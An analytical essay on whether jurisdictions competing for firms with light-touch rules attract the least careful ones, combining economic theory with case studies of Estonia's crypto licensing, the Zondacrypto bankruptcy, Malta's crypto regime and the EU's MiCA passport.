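# Do jurisdictions that compete for innovative firms attract the least careful ones?

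## How a jurisdiction's rules decide which firms it attracts

Regulatory competition is the practice of governments adjusting their rules to attract or keep firms that can choose where to set up or get licensed. It matters most for businesses with few physical assets. An online casino, a crypto exchange or a holding company needs a legal address and a permit more than a particular location, so a small country can win a visible share of a world industry by passing a statute and opening a licensing office. Large financial centres compete too. Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2024) point out in *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres* that regulators in three of the four top-ranked centres (London, Hong Kong and Singapore, but not New York) have an explicit objective to promote competitiveness. Governments now make similar bids for frontier AI developers, the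 companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects those companies to respond strategically.

Jurisdictions often compete for firms by offering a light-touch regime, which is a set of rules with low entry requirements, little supervision, or both. Firms like such regimes for many reasons, most of them innocent. The worry is adverse selection, which occurs when the firms that accept an offer are a worse mix than all the firms that could have accepted it, because the worst firms gain the most from it. Here, "worst" means least careful with customers' money, with the risk of crime, or with safety. A light-touch regime that attracts many firms no worse than their industry's average may have other problems, but not adverse selection.

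The standard economic account of adverse selection is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers of used cars know whether their cars are good but buyers don't, so good cars and bad ones ("lemons") sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, which lowers the price again. In Akerlof's numerical example, trade stops altogether, even though buyers value every car 50% more than its owner does.

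A government licence is one remedy, because an official inspects the seller so the buyer doesn't have to. Governments mostly compete over home licences, which a firm gets from the jurisdiction where it is based or registered. A host-market rule, by contrast, binds any firm serving customers in a territory, wherever the firm is based. A firm can escape such a rule by giving up those customers, but not by moving its office.

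### When customers cannot judge the regulator

*The New Systems Competition* (Sinn, 2001) starts from the "selection principle" that states take on the tasks private markets have failed at. If so, competition between governments returns those tasks to a market, where it will probably fail for the same reasons. Governments set quality rules, for example, because buyers can't judge quality themselves. Customers who can't judge a bank are unlikely to be better at judging a foreign bank supervisor.

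Sinn works this through for banks. The buyer of a bank's bond can't watch what the bank does with the money, and the bank's owners can lose no more than the capital they put in. In an invented example, a bank lends out 100, with 5 from its owners and 95 from bondholders. A safe loan returns 110 for certain and leaves the owners 15. A gamble has a 70% chance of returning 130 and otherwise returns nothing, so it brings in only 91 on average. Yet the gamble leaves the owners 24.5 on average, because the bondholders bear nearly all of the loss when it fails. Capital requirements are meant to prevent this by making owners put up more of the money. If the owners had to put up 50, the safe loan would leave them 60 and the gamble an average of 56, so they would make the safe loan.

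A supervisor who quietly relaxes the requirement therefore benefits the owners at the bondholders' expense. If the bondholders live in the same country, this transfer brings no national gain, and the country also ends up with worse loans. If they live abroad, the country can gain overall, and in Sinn's analysis the gain grows with the foreign share. Every supervisor faces the same temptation, which leads to what Sinn calls a "competition of laxity". Licences for online gambling or crypto trading are close to the extreme case, since nearly all the customers of firms licensed in a small country live elsewhere.

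Despite its name, the selection principle is about which tasks governments take on, not which firms move. The banks in Sinn's theory are all alike, and any of them would gamble under lax rules. His theory therefore predicts that lax rules make firms worse, but not that they attract bad firms, which would need a separate argument. His evidence is also slight. He attributes the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 to lax supervision, but he asserts that competition caused the lax supervision without showing how.

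In *Level Playing Fields in International Financial Regulation*, Morrison and White (2009) model banks that differ in quality and regulators that differ in ability. Banks prefer the abler regulator because its licence is worth more to them. That regulator can therefore choose the best applicants, which leaves the weaker regulator with the rest and its country with a smaller and less efficient banking sector. They call this the cherry-picking effect.

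In Morrison and White's model, good banks are attracted by a regulator's skill rather than its strictness. Haufler and Maier (2017), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, point out that capital requirements in this model are a substitute for skill, so a high requirement suggests a less skilled regulator. A country with poor inspectors has to require more capital than one with good inspectors. Ranking jurisdictions by the strictness of their written rules may therefore put the least skilled regulators at the top.

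Morrison and White (2008), summarising the paper before it appeared, say that whether a common standard helps depends on how much the regulators differ in ability. A common standard protects the weaker country from cherry-picking, but it lowers the better country's standard towards what the weaker one can manage. This loss is small when the regulators have similar abilities, so a common standard is then worth having, but when their abilities differ a lot, each country does better to set its own. Cherry-picking also does less harm when banks can hold licences in several countries, because a bank that has satisfied a second regulator is the same sort of bank whichever country licensed it first. The remaining harm comes only through the local banks that fail to get a second licence.

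Even in theory, competition should loosen rules only so far. Cañón Salazar and colleagues model two regulators who each weigh growth against stability. Some banks can move and others only threaten to, and the regulators can't tell which are which. If one regulator cares much more about growth than the other, the other stops trying to attract the mobile banks, and both set the rules they would have chosen without competition. If their priorities are close, both sometimes cut their standards below that level to win business. Neither goes as far as the rules banks would like best, because each takes the losses from bank failures into account. The supervisor in Sinn's model has good reason to ignore those losses, because the bondholders who bear them are abroad. The models' results differ largely because of their assumptions about who pays when a firm fails.

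### Delaware and the case for competition

The optimistic theory comes from a debate over American company law. A US company may incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law determines what its managers owe shareholders. Most public corporations choose Delaware. In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), the law professor William Cary argued that Delaware had won this business by pleasing managers, who pick the state, at the expense of shareholders, and he called this a race for the bottom. Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that if Delaware law let managers exploit shareholders, investors would pay less for Delaware shares. Capital would then cost Delaware companies more, and their managers would lose out to better-governed rivals or to a takeover. States would therefore have to compete by offering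 law that shareholders are willing to pay for.

Roberta Romano, whose *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano (2014)) surveys the dispute, has been the main defender of Winter's side. Her best-known addition is that companies can trust Delaware not to let its law deteriorate after they incorporate there, because it is a small state that depends unusually heavily on incorporation fees.

Cary and Winter both think that a firm goes where the law suits whoever makes the choice. They disagree about whether the people who bear the cost can see the choice and charge for it. A fund manager can look up where a company is incorporated and pay less for its shares. Most gamblers with frozen accounts never checked which island issued the casino's licence, and wouldn't have known what to conclude from it. This is Sinn's point again, and it suggests that Delaware is a poor guide to markets whose customers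 are amateurs.

Even for Delaware, the optimistic view needs qualifying. In *The Market for Corporate Law*, Bar-Gill, Barzuza and Bebchuk build a model in which competition between states produces the best rules on most matters, but not on those that substantially affect what managers get for themselves. On those matters, the managers who choose where to incorporate have different interests from shareholders. In *Delaware's Competition*, Roe (2003) argues that the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, which takes over big issues or threatens to. If Roe is right, some of the credit for good Delaware law belongs to the federal government, whose authority firms can't escape by reincorporating in another state.

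*Should Corporate Law Go Private* (2025) describes states as selling different products to different kinds of company, rather than placing them on a single scale from lax to strict. States don't always do this well. Interest groups shaped Delaware's 2025 amendments in ways that look inconsistent with the state's own aim of keeping its customers.

Strict rules can also help a country's firms compete when customers can't judge each firm for themselves. In Haufler and Maier's model, banks differ in how well they monitor their loans. Borrowers want a bank that monitors well, but no bank can prove on its own that it does. A higher capital requirement drives the weakest banks out of the market. Borrowers know this, so they treat the national standard as a sign of average quality and pay more for loans from that country. If the requirement starts low, the gain in reputation from raising it can outweigh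 the cost of the extra capital, and the stricter country's banks then win market share.

Haufler and Maier give the example of Switzerland, which set a core capital ratio of 10 per cent for its largest banks, well above the international standard of 7. Swiss banks' share of European lending to the private sector rose from under 4 per cent in 2008 to 6.5 per cent in 2015. This is one country over seven years, and its share could have risen for many other reasons, but the example counts against the assumption that tighter rules must drive business away.

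### A strict licence and a light one

Suppose two jurisdictions license the same trade, one strictly and one lightly. The strict licence is worth 12 a year to a firm, because customers trust it and banks will open accounts for firms that hold it. The light licence is worth 8. A careful firm already does most of what the strict regime requires, so complying with it costs the firm only 2. A careless firm would have to overhaul its operations, at a cost of 10. Complying with the light regime costs either firm 1.

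The careful firm nets 10 with the strict licence and 7 with the light one, so it picks strict. The careless firm nets 2 with the strict licence and 7 with the light one, so it picks light. The light regime ends up with all the careless firms, even though nobody has lied or taken a bribe.

| Situation | Careful firm nets (strict / light) | Careless firm nets (strict / light) | Who takes the light licence |
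|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 / 7 | 2 / 7 | Careless firm only |
| Buyers can't tell the licences apart, and both are worth 8 | 6 / 7 | −2 / 7 | Both |
| Moving to the light regime costs 4 | 10 / 3 | 2 / 3 | Careless firm only |
| Moving to the light regime costs 6 | 10 / 1 | 2 / 1 | Neither |
| A host-market rule cuts the light licence's value to 1 | 10 / 0 | 2 / 0 | Neither |

All five rows follow from one comparison. Going light saves the careful firm 1 in compliance costs and the careless firm 9. The price of going light is the licence value the firm gives up plus whatever it costs to move. In symbols, a firm goes light when

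*c*(strict) − *c*(light) > [*V*(strict) − *V*(light)] + *m*

where *c* is the cost of compliance, *V* the value of the licence and *m* the cost of moving. At a price below 1 both firms go light. Between 1 and 9 only the careless firm does, and above 9 neither does. The prices in the table, from the top, are 4, 0, 8, 10 and 11.

So adverse selection occurs in the middle of the range, since a light licence attracts every firm if it is as good as a strict one and no firm if it is nearly worthless. This means a half-measure can make the mix of firms worse. Suppose the price is 0 and both firms have chosen the light licence. Newspapers then start warning customers about light licences, and the price rises to 2 even though the jurisdiction has not changed its law. The careful firm leaves and the careless firm stays. The regime now has fewer firms, and they are less careful on average, much as Akerlof's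 car market loses its better cars as it shrinks.

The usual policy tools all change how much a firm gives up by choosing a light licence over a strict one. A passport, which lets a firm serve a whole group of countries on a licence from one of them, reduces this loss by bringing the value of a light licence closer to that of a strict one. Gatekeepers are private parties, such as banks, insurers or payment processors, that can stop a firm from operating by refusing to deal with it. If they shun light licences, the loss grows, as it does under a host-market rule. A substance requirement, which obliges a licensed firm to have real staff, managers or business in the licensing jurisdiction, raises the cost of moving.

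The example rests on a large assumption, that the firm with high compliance costs is the careless one. Consider a third firm, a start-up with careful engineers and no compliance department. Strict compliance also costs it 10, nearly all of it for lawyers and paperwork, so it makes the same choice as the careless firm in every row of the table. Governments that offer light-touch regimes to innovative industries generally say they want to attract firms like this, and the theory does not rule out that they will. Rules sort firms by what compliance costs them, which reflects how careful they are only to the extent that the rules are about care. Keeping customers' money in a separate account costs an honest firm of any size little but would ruin one that has been spending the money, whereas a two-hundred-page application form mainly sorts firms by size.

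### Telling bad arrivals from bad rules

Suppose a jurisdiction with light rules ends up with a bad record. The selection effect is the part of that record due to which firms the jurisdiction attracted, and the rule effect is the part due to how its rules let any firm behave once there. Displacement happens when one jurisdiction tightens its rules and the firms it pushes out move to a laxer one.

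Another invented example shows why the first two are hard to separate. Suppose that 1 in 100 careful firms seriously harms its customers each year under strict rules, and 2 in 100 do under light rules. For careless firms the figures are 4 and 10. If the strict jurisdiction has only careful firms and the light one only careless firms, their rates of harm are 1 per cent and 10 per cent. Three points of that nine-point gap are due to selection alone, because they would remain if all the firms were under strict rules (4 against 1). One point is due to the rules alone, because light rules would raise the careful firms' rate by that much (from 1 to 2). The other five points arise only when careless firms operate under light rules, so they can't be assigned to either selection or the rules alone.

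To the extent that a light jurisdiction's record reflects selection, the same firms would have done the same harm elsewhere, and the jurisdiction has mostly moved that harm to itself. A rule effect, in which light rules make firms less careful, increases total harm. Tightening the rules should remove a rule effect, but it may only push firms elsewhere if the cause is selection.

The most direct evidence of selection is firms' records from before they moved. A researcher would compare the past sanctions, complaints, lawsuits and bankruptcies of the firms that moved, and of their owners, with those of similar firms that could have moved but stayed. If the firms that moved already had worse records, the light rules can't have caused that difference.

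Researchers can isolate the effect of a jurisdiction's rules by comparing the same firm under different rules. They can compare a firm before and after it moves, but a firm may move because it already plans to take more risk, and the comparison would then wrongly attribute that risk to the new rules. A rule change that applies to firms already in place gives cleaner evidence, provided the researcher follows the same firms throughout. Otherwise, the worst firms can leave when the rules tighten, which improves the average even if no firm behaves better. The best comparison would be of one firm under two supervisors. American banking comes close to this, and *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* reports that the relative leniency of state regulators towards a particular bank predicts that bank's later distress.

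To show that firms moved when one jurisdiction tightened its rules, a researcher has to trace them individually. This means taking the list of firms that lost or gave up their licences and looking for the same owners, directors or brands in the registers of laxer jurisdictions over the following months. A jump in the number of firms in a neighbouring jurisdiction isn't enough, because it can happen without any firm moving. In Haufler and Maier's model, for example, tighter rules in one country cut its lending, and the gap in the market draws additional, weaker banks into business in the neighbouring country, so that its banking sector grows and the average quality of its banks falls.

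*Explaining Delaware's Dominance* (2025) notes a documented association between Delaware incorporation and higher shareholder value. Comparing average values can't show whether Delaware's law makes companies worth more or whether more valuable companies choose Delaware.

Public argument about light-touch regimes usually rests on even weaker evidence, a count of scandals. A count doesn't adjust for the number of firms licensed. A jurisdiction with twelve scandals among 1,200 licence holders will get worse press than one with three among 60, though its rate is 1 per cent rather than 5 per cent. A count also doesn't show whether firms fail more often there than elsewhere. If one crypto exchange in ten collapses regardless of where it is licensed, a light-touch jurisdiction that loses one in ten is typical. Finally, a count includes only the failures that somebody found. A regulator with forty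 inspectors will find and publish misconduct, which raises its country's count, while a regulator with two can go years without a case.

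## Estonia's crypto licences

By mid-2021, Estonia, a country of about 1.3 million people, had registered nearly 55 per cent of the world's crypto firms, according to one unofficial count. Its regulator then surveyed those firms and published the results, which provide evidence about the licence holders as a group, not just those involved in scandals.

The regulator was the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), whose main job is to collect reports of suspected money laundering and pass them to investigators. It began licensing crypto firms on 27 November 2017. It issued one licence for exchanging crypto for ordinary money and another for keeping crypto in customers' wallets, and many firms took both. The FIU admits in *The Risks Related to Virtual Asset Service Providers in Estonia* (2022) that in practice it could refuse an applicant only if somebody connected with the firm had a criminal conviction.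 Until 2020, firms did not need a place of business in Estonia.

Many licence holders told the FIU that they had applied in Estonia only because a licence there was easy and cheap to get. Corporate service providers, which set up and administer companies for foreigners, advertised the Estonian licence abroad as a mark of quality that would reassure customers about their money. They prepared the applications, supplied addresses and directors, and sold companies that already held a licence.

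A licence that costs little and impresses customers about as much as a strict one should attract both careful and careless firms, as in the second row of the earlier table. So the rush to Estonia is not by itself evidence of adverse selection. But none of the world's 30 largest crypto exchanges held an Estonian licence at the end of 2021.

### What the FIU's survey found

In the summer of 2021 the FIU sent a compulsory questionnaire to all 603 firms with a valid licence, and 513 replied. Of these, 173 had never started trading and another 87 had handled less than €2,000 of business in the past year. The remaining 253 active firms had 2 million active customers and handled transactions worth €20.3 billion. Fifteen firms accounted for more than 85 per cent of that total.

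Few of the firms had much to do with Estonia. About five-sixths had only one Estonian person or company among their registered owners and board members. Fewer than a tenth were clearly Estonian, and nearly three-quarters had a corporate service provider among their associates. Four Tallinn addresses were the first place of business for 426 firms, 226 of them in a single building. The 15 largest firms together had 27 employees in Estonia and paid about €1 million in tax there over 21 months.

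Those 15 firms also had few customers in Estonia, about 13,500, or 0.6 per cent of the total. They could not say where roughly half of their customers lived, a bad sign in a business that is supposed to identify them. Of the rest, a little under two-thirds were in Europe, mostly in Poland, France and Britain. Sinn expects a supervisor to be lax in this situation, because foreigners bear nearly all the losses.

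Requests from foreign authorities to the FIU about crypto firms rose from 3 in 2017 to 69 in 2020 and about 100 in the first ten months of 2021. By then they made up 18 per cent of all the foreign requests the FIU received. Estonian police separately received 126 requests for legal assistance about these firms between January 2019 and August 2021. Most came from Poland, Germany and the United States, and most concerned online fraud.

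The FIU was inconsistent about how serious these problems were. It stated at the start of its study that most licence holders have good links with Estonia and manage their risks adequately, but concluded that most of them carry out far too few checks on customers. The figures fit the harsher view, since nearly three-quarters of the active firms, including four of the 15 largest, did not report a single suspicious transaction in 2021.

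### How many licences there were

Published counts of Estonian licences conflict, partly because some cover licences and others companies. The FIU's figures for the first four years include both.

| Period | Licences issued | Licences ended | Companies licensed at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Nov 2017 to end of 2018 | 1,130 | 37 | 603 |
| 2019 | 1,305 | 97 | 1,234 |
| 2020 | 325 | 1,808 | 473 |
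| 2021 | 86 | 329 | 381 |

The often-quoted figures of more than 1,000 revocations in 2020 and about 2,000 by October 2021 both fit the table. The FIU ended 1,808 licences in 2020, which probably means about 1,000 companies, since most firms held two. In total, it had ended 1,942 licences by the end of 2020 and 2,271 by the end of 2021.

*Estonia's Licensed Crypto Firms Drop 80% under New Regulatory Regime* (Oladipupo, 2023) reports 489 licences on 15 March 2022, although only 381 companies were licensed at the end of 2021 and the FIU was issuing few new licences. Some firms probably still held both of the old licences, which the FIU had replaced with a single joint licence in March 2020. The FIU cancelled the remaining old licences during 2022.

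Headlines reported an 80 per cent fall in licences, to 100 by 1 May 2023, but the number of companies holding them had fallen by closer to three-quarters since the end of 2021. The number was 53 at the end of 2023. *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2025), by MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe committee that evaluates countries' defences against money laundering, counts 39 firms in May 2025, while Chambers' legal guide *Fintech 2026* (2026) puts the number at around 50. These licences have lapsed because the EU's crypto regulation, MiCA, requires a new one. By 1 July 2026, one Estonian firm had obtained it and about ten were waiting, according to Деловые ведомости's *Новые правила поджимают* (2026).

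### The 2022 law

Estonia's first attempt at a substance requirement failed. From March 2020 a licensed firm needed a place of business in Estonia and a local contact person, but corporate service providers sold both. The same person served as the contact for many firms, and inspectors who visited the registered addresses sometimes found nobody there. The FIU concluded that the amendments had not fulfilled their purpose.

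The second attempt took effect on 15 March 2022 and set requirements that firms could less easily meet by renting what they needed. The minimum share capital rose from €12,000 to €100,000, or €250,000 for firms that transfer crypto on customers' behalf. The application fee rose from €3,300 to €10,000. Applicants had to give details of their directors' qualifications and experience, their IT systems and their business plan. They also needed an internal and an external auditor. The management board had to be in Estonia, and the FIU could refuse a firm whose business had no real connection with the country.

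The law also applied to firms that already had a licence. They had until 15 June 2022 to submit documents showing that they complied, and the FIU then re-examined them one by one and interviewed their directors. The payment firm Wert waited 14 months for its renewal, according to its *Our VASP license has been renewed*, and CoinsPaid waited 15 months.

CoinDesk's *Estonia's Registered Crypto Firms Drop 80%* reports that the FIU found some people who were on management boards without knowing it and others who had invented their credentials. The Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit (2024), in its 2023 yearbook, describes business plans from different companies that shared the same financial forecasts, logical errors and spelling mistakes. One firm's Estonian directors had moved abroad, so it replaced them with an IT employee, a friend of theirs who took the job unpaid. He could not count the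 zeros in the company's transaction volume when an official showed him the figure on paper.

Between March 2022 and May 2023, 389 licences ended. Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) revoked about half of them, and firms gave up the rest, nearly 200. The FIU (2023) reports in its yearbook for 2022 that firms often surrendered their licence after officials had pointed out what was wrong. Five of the ten firms whose inspections it completed that year gave up their business. But a small, honest firm without €100,000 to spare would also have handed back its licence, and the total does not separate such firms from those that left after officials found problems.

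The firms that remained at the end of 2023 had five employees each on average, compared with just over one in 2021. The averages alone don't show whether firms hired people to satisfy the law or the firms with the fewest staff left, but the large number of departures suggests that the second explains much of the increase.

### Were they worse than crypto firms elsewhere?

Most of the 2,000 cancelled licences probably did not belong to bad firms. The FIU gives inactivity as the main reason for the 2020 cancellations. The law required a firm to start business within six months of getting its licence, and many had not. Others failed to meet the new requirements of that March. The FIU does not publish how many licences were cancelled for each reason, but it does report that 8 cancellations in 2020 followed a supervisory inspection. From 2018 to 2021 there were 60 such cancellations, under 3 per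 cent of the total.

The FIU inspected very few firms, so that low number does not show that they followed the rules. It made 13 on-site visits in 2020 and 14 in 2021, and found deficiencies in every inspection. It also made 864 remote checks in 2020 and 606 in 2021, but many firms did not answer its requests.

Dormant licences were sometimes harmful too. According to the 2022 yearbook, corporate service providers obtained licences for new companies, opened bank accounts for them and sold the companies to non-residents, some of whom used them to move criminal money. In another case, a company that had told the authorities it was suspending business was found to have close ties to the crypto exchange Chatex, which cited the company's licence on its website. The FIU cancelled that licence in autumn 2021.

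The most damning statistic comes from the FIU's head, Matis Mäeker. He writes in the 2023 yearbook that when about 600 companies held licences, some 95 per cent of them had at least one adverse item in the agency's files relating to money laundering, about either the firm or somebody connected with it. One item is a low bar, though. Most firms used a corporate service provider, and many shared the same few, so one agent with a bad reputation could have put a mark against dozens of clients. Mäeker had also been publicly arguing for a purge of the market since 2021. There is no matching figure for crypto firms licensed in Germany or Singapore, so we cannot tell how unusual Estonia's was.

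The foreign requests have a similar problem, because they rose steeply but so did business. The FIU estimates that turnover in the year to July 2021 was about 8.5 times that of 2019. Requests in 2021 were running at about 7.5 times their 2019 level, so requests per euro handled did not clearly rise. This comparison is rough, because many requests concerned crimes committed some years earlier, when turnover was lower.

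The applicants' histories are better evidence of selection. From 2020 the FIU could look beyond criminal convictions, and it found that most of the companies applying for new or amended licences did not meet the legal standard. Their owners or directors had past bankruptcies, were suspects in criminal cases, or had poor reputations according to public sources, and some had given the FIU false information. But this evidence lacks a comparison with applicants for crypto licences in stricter countries over the same years.

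The effect of lax rules on firms' behaviour is easier to see. According to the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit (2022), Estonia's 2020 national risk assessment blamed weak entry requirements, poor supervisory capacity and firms with no actual link to the country. Because staff and directors were abroad, officials could not question anyone or inspect much, and a firm that did nothing about suspicious customers ran little risk of punishment. Some of the firms that never filed a report might have done so if the regulator had checked.

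Adverse selection in Estonia is therefore plausible but unproven. The regime let in bad firms and a great many empty ones, but the Estonian figures can't show whether it drew a worse mix than the crypto industry as a whole, which also had plenty of frauds in those years.

### Where the firms went

The 2022 yearbook states that firms that could not operate legally in Estonia "decided to move to a jurisdiction with more lax" requirements and supervision. It does not identify the jurisdictions or give the number of firms that moved. Lithuania and Poland, which were both in the EU and offered simple registration, are the usual candidates. Most companies with Estonian licences already kept their accounts at Lithuanian payment institutions rather than in Estonia. By the end of 2023, the FIU was describing Lithuania as a country that had attracted crypto firms by positioning itself as friendly to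 financial technology.

Estonia had 253 active crypto firms in mid-2021 and 53 licences of any kind at the end of 2023, so between 200 and 250 active firms lost or gave up their licence. That is roughly the largest number of active firms that could have moved to other countries. Any growth elsewhere beyond that must have come from new firms, firms from countries other than Estonia, or shells that corporate service providers had set up again abroad. Growth in the Lithuanian or Polish register would not show how many firms moved from Estonia, because the crypto boom of 2021 produced new firms everywhere.

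Payeer, an exchange with an Estonian licence, applied in October 2021 to change its owner and management. The FIU found public reports linking the applicant to frauds in which customers had lost their money, and told the company that it intended to withdraw the licence. Payeer gave up the licence instead, effective January 2023. In 2024 Lithuania's Financial Crime Investigation Service fined a Lithuanian company running the Payeer exchange more than €9 million, mostly for breaching sanctions against Russia. This is the kind of displacement the FIU described, though one case doesn't show how common it was.

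### Zondacrypto

The worst known failure under an Estonian crypto licence was that of Zondacrypto, successor to the Polish exchange BitBay, and the firm had passed the stricter test. Its operating company, BB Trade Estonia, got its licence in October 2020, after the first tightening of the rules, and hired the law firm Sorainen to help it renew under the 2022 law. It kept the licence until 29 June 2026.

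The FIU had by then partly suspended the company's licence. On 18 May it barred the company from taking new customers or new money and ordered it to put its affairs in order. The company did not reply, and the FIU revoked the licence shortly before it was due to expire. Estonian prosecutors had opened a money-laundering case in May, after Polish investigators started their own, according to Деловые ведомости's *Скандальная криптоплатформа лишилась лицензии в Эстонии* (2026).

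A court in Tallinn declared the company bankrupt on 27 August. Rzeczpospolita's *Zondacrypto była winna dłużnikom ponad 400 mln euro* (2026) puts its debts at €431.9 million at least and its known assets at about €167,000. The court-appointed trustee believes the company may have been insolvent since late 2022, when it lost access to a wallet holding about 4,500 bitcoins. Its chief executive has said BitBay's founder promised to hand over the keys and then disappeared. The exchange kept taking deposits for three more years, according to Money.pl's *432 mln euro długu. Ujawniamy, co estoński sąd znalazł w Zondacrypto* (2026). In that time it trained Polish police officers and prosecutors in cryptocurrency and signed a sponsorship deal with the Polish Olympic Committee.

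If its renewal took as long as Wert's and CoinsPaid's, the FIU approved it in the second half of 2023, when the bitcoins were already out of reach. The re-examination would not have revealed this. The FIU explains in *The Financial Intelligence Unit revokes the operating licence* (2026) that it mainly checks whether a company's documents meet the legal requirements. It has no mandate to check whether customers' assets are safe or even exist. It had pointed out this gap in the 2022 yearbook, just after the American-run exchange FTX collapsed, and predicted more bankruptcies.

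The 2022 law's strict requirements for directors, auditors and offices removed shell companies. But a well-funded exchange with good lawyers could meet all of them even if most of its customers' money was missing. The minimum share capital, €250,000 at most, would have covered less than a thousandth of zondacrypto's debts. International ratings did not reflect this weakness either. In September 2025, MONEYVAL raised Estonia from "partially compliant" to "largely compliant" on the standard that covers crypto firms, but its follow-up reviews assess the law only on paper and cover money laundering, not solvency. Estonia has since made its financial regulator responsible for overseeing the finances of crypto firms, but only those with the new EU licence.

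Zondacrypto also sought a licence in Cyprus, which would have let it keep taking deposits in Poland and anywhere else in the EU. Rzeczpospolita's *Zondacrypto była o włos od przetrwania* (2026) reports that the insolvent exchange spent heavily on law firms there to obtain it. Poland's financial regulator and its internal security agency, acting on information from prosecutors, stopped the attempt at the last moment.

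## Malta and the EU-wide crypto licence

Before zondacrypto held an Estonian licence, it planned to move to Malta. In May 2018 the exchange, then called BitBay, announced that it was leaving Poland because its last Polish bank had stopped serving it. Malta's government was promoting the country as "Blockchain Island" at the time, and bigger exchanges were making similar announcements. Binance, which became the world's largest exchange, announced a Maltese office in March 2018, the same month Japan's regulator warned it for serving Japanese customers without registration. Malta's prime minister, Joseph Muscat, publicly welcomed it. OKEx, now OKX, followed in April.

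The law was much stricter than the publicity suggested. Under the Virtual Financial Assets Act, which took effect on 1 November 2018, a firm had to apply for a licence through an agent, typically a law or accountancy firm registered with the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA). The agent had to be satisfied that the firm was fit to hold a licence before submitting the application. An exchange needed €730,000 of capital, while a crypto firm in Estonia then needed only the €2,500 required of any private limited company. The Maltese exchange also had to appoint compliance and money-laundering officers, keep customers' assets separate from its own and have its IT systems audited.

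Firms already operating in Malta had a one-year grace period, and most never applied for a licence. Press reports in April 2020 put the number that hadn't applied at 57, about 70 per cent of the firms that had used the grace period. Licensing was slow for the rest. Crypto.com, one of the first large platforms to be licensed, announced its full licence only in May 2021. Of the three exchanges that had announced a move to Malta in spring 2018, only OKX obtained a Maltese licence, through an affiliate, while BitBay went to Estonia.

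Binance never got a Maltese licence. In February 2020, after newspapers had described the company as Maltese for two years, the MFSA announced that it had not authorised Binance and did not supervise it. In 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in the United States to failing to maintain proper money-laundering controls, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Malta's law may therefore have kept out a careless firm, although cost and delay could have put Binance off as much as scrutiny did. The law didn't stop Binance from serving Europeans, or from benefiting for two years from being associated with a country that regulated crypto.

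Malta welcomed crypto firms, then introduced a demanding licence, and ended up with few of them. Estonia, by contrast, had issued 1,130 licences by the end of 2018. A Maltese licence was also worth less than one would expect from its price, because until the end of 2024 it gave no right to serve customers in the rest of the EU.

### One rulebook and 27 countries

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to exchanges, brokers and firms that hold customers' crypto since 30 December 2024. It sets the same requirements in every member state for capital, management, custody and conflicts of interest. Some of these requirements are looser than Malta's earlier ones. For example, a trading platform needs at least €150,000 of capital, about a fifth of what Malta used to require, though a firm with large overheads needs more.

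The rules are the same across the EU, but each country's own authority decides whether an applicant meets them, and then supervises the firm. The licence also lets the firm serve other EU countries, which is known as passporting. The firm tells its home authority which countries it wants to serve, and the home authority notifies them within ten working days. The firm has to wait at most 15 days after giving notice before it can start. Those countries' authorities don't examine the firm again and can't refuse it. If they later suspect wrongdoing, they have to take it to the home authority first, and can act themselves only if that fails.

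So a person in Poland or Italy who opens an account may depend on how carefully a regulator in Malta or Cyprus vetted the firm. Before MiCA, a firm licensed by a lenient authority could legally serve residents of other countries only as far as those countries allowed. Now the most lenient authority in effect sets the entry standard for the whole EU, at least for firms willing to seek it out.

Malta has just over half a million inhabitants and had already built an industry on licensing gambling firms whose players live elsewhere. Nearly all the customers of a large crypto exchange licensed there also live abroad, and the EU's common rules do nothing to reduce the temptation to regulate loosely that Sinn describes.

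It is less obvious that the passport produces adverse selection. In the earlier example, choosing the lenient country saved a careful firm 1 and a careless firm 9. Suppose common rules shrink those savings to 0.2 and 3, since only differences in enforcement remain. The passport also makes a lenient country's licence worth the same as a strict one's, so a firm that chooses the lenient country loses only the cost of moving. If moving costs 1, only the careless firm moves, but if it costs nothing, both do.

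A global exchange arriving from outside the EU has to set up somewhere in the EU, so choosing Malta over Germany costs it little or no extra money. Even careful exchanges would choose the easier authority, if only to save a few months, so we would expect big platforms to cluster in one small country whether or not they are careful. Firms that leave an established European home for a more lenient one would be better evidence, because leaving is expensive and only a firm with a lot to gain would do it.

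### ESMA's review of one licence

Malta licensed OKX and Crypto.com in January 2025, within a month of the new rules taking effect. By June, Reuters had quoted a senior regulatory official who, according to CoinGeek, questioned how one of the EU's smallest countries could approve so many firms so quickly with fewer staff than its bigger peers. Malta's speed alone was not unusual, since the Dutch authority issued its first licences on the day the rules took effect, having accepted applications months earlier.

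On 10 July 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators, published a review of how Malta's MFSA had authorised and begun to supervise a single unnamed firm. BusinessNow.mt reports that the MFSA fully met expectations on its supervisory set-up and resources, largely met them on supervision, and only partially met them on authorisation.

In its first rating, which covers the official's question about staff, ESMA found that the MFSA had "a good level of expertise" and enough people. But it said the authorisation process "should have been more thorough" and that the MFSA should have taken long enough to check the firm against the rules. Several issues that ESMA considered material were still unresolved when the MFSA granted the licence.

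ESMA's advice to every national authority gives an idea of what those issues were. Regulation Tomorrow lists five areas that ESMA wanted them to examine closely:

- whether a firm's staff and systems can keep up with its growth
- conflicts of interest, including those that arise when one firm provides several services
- governance and dealings with other companies in the same group
- IT systems, including reliance on the group and on outside suppliers
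- decentralised products, including the promotion of services that no authority regulates

The list probably reflects what the reviewers found in Malta, though some of it may come from their knowledge of the industry. These items matter for supervision. If a licensed company depends on a parent outside the EU for its technology and decisions, the supervisor has authority over an office that doesn't run the business. Estonia had the same difficulty with firms whose directors lived abroad.

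Estonia's regulator, however, had lacked the staff and the legal powers to do better. ESMA's ratings suggest that Malta had the means and still granted a licence too early. Malta may have rushed to win business, or it may have trusted a firm it thought it knew. MiCA allowed a simplified procedure for firms that already held a national licence, so a quick decision could be legitimate if the earlier checks had been good.

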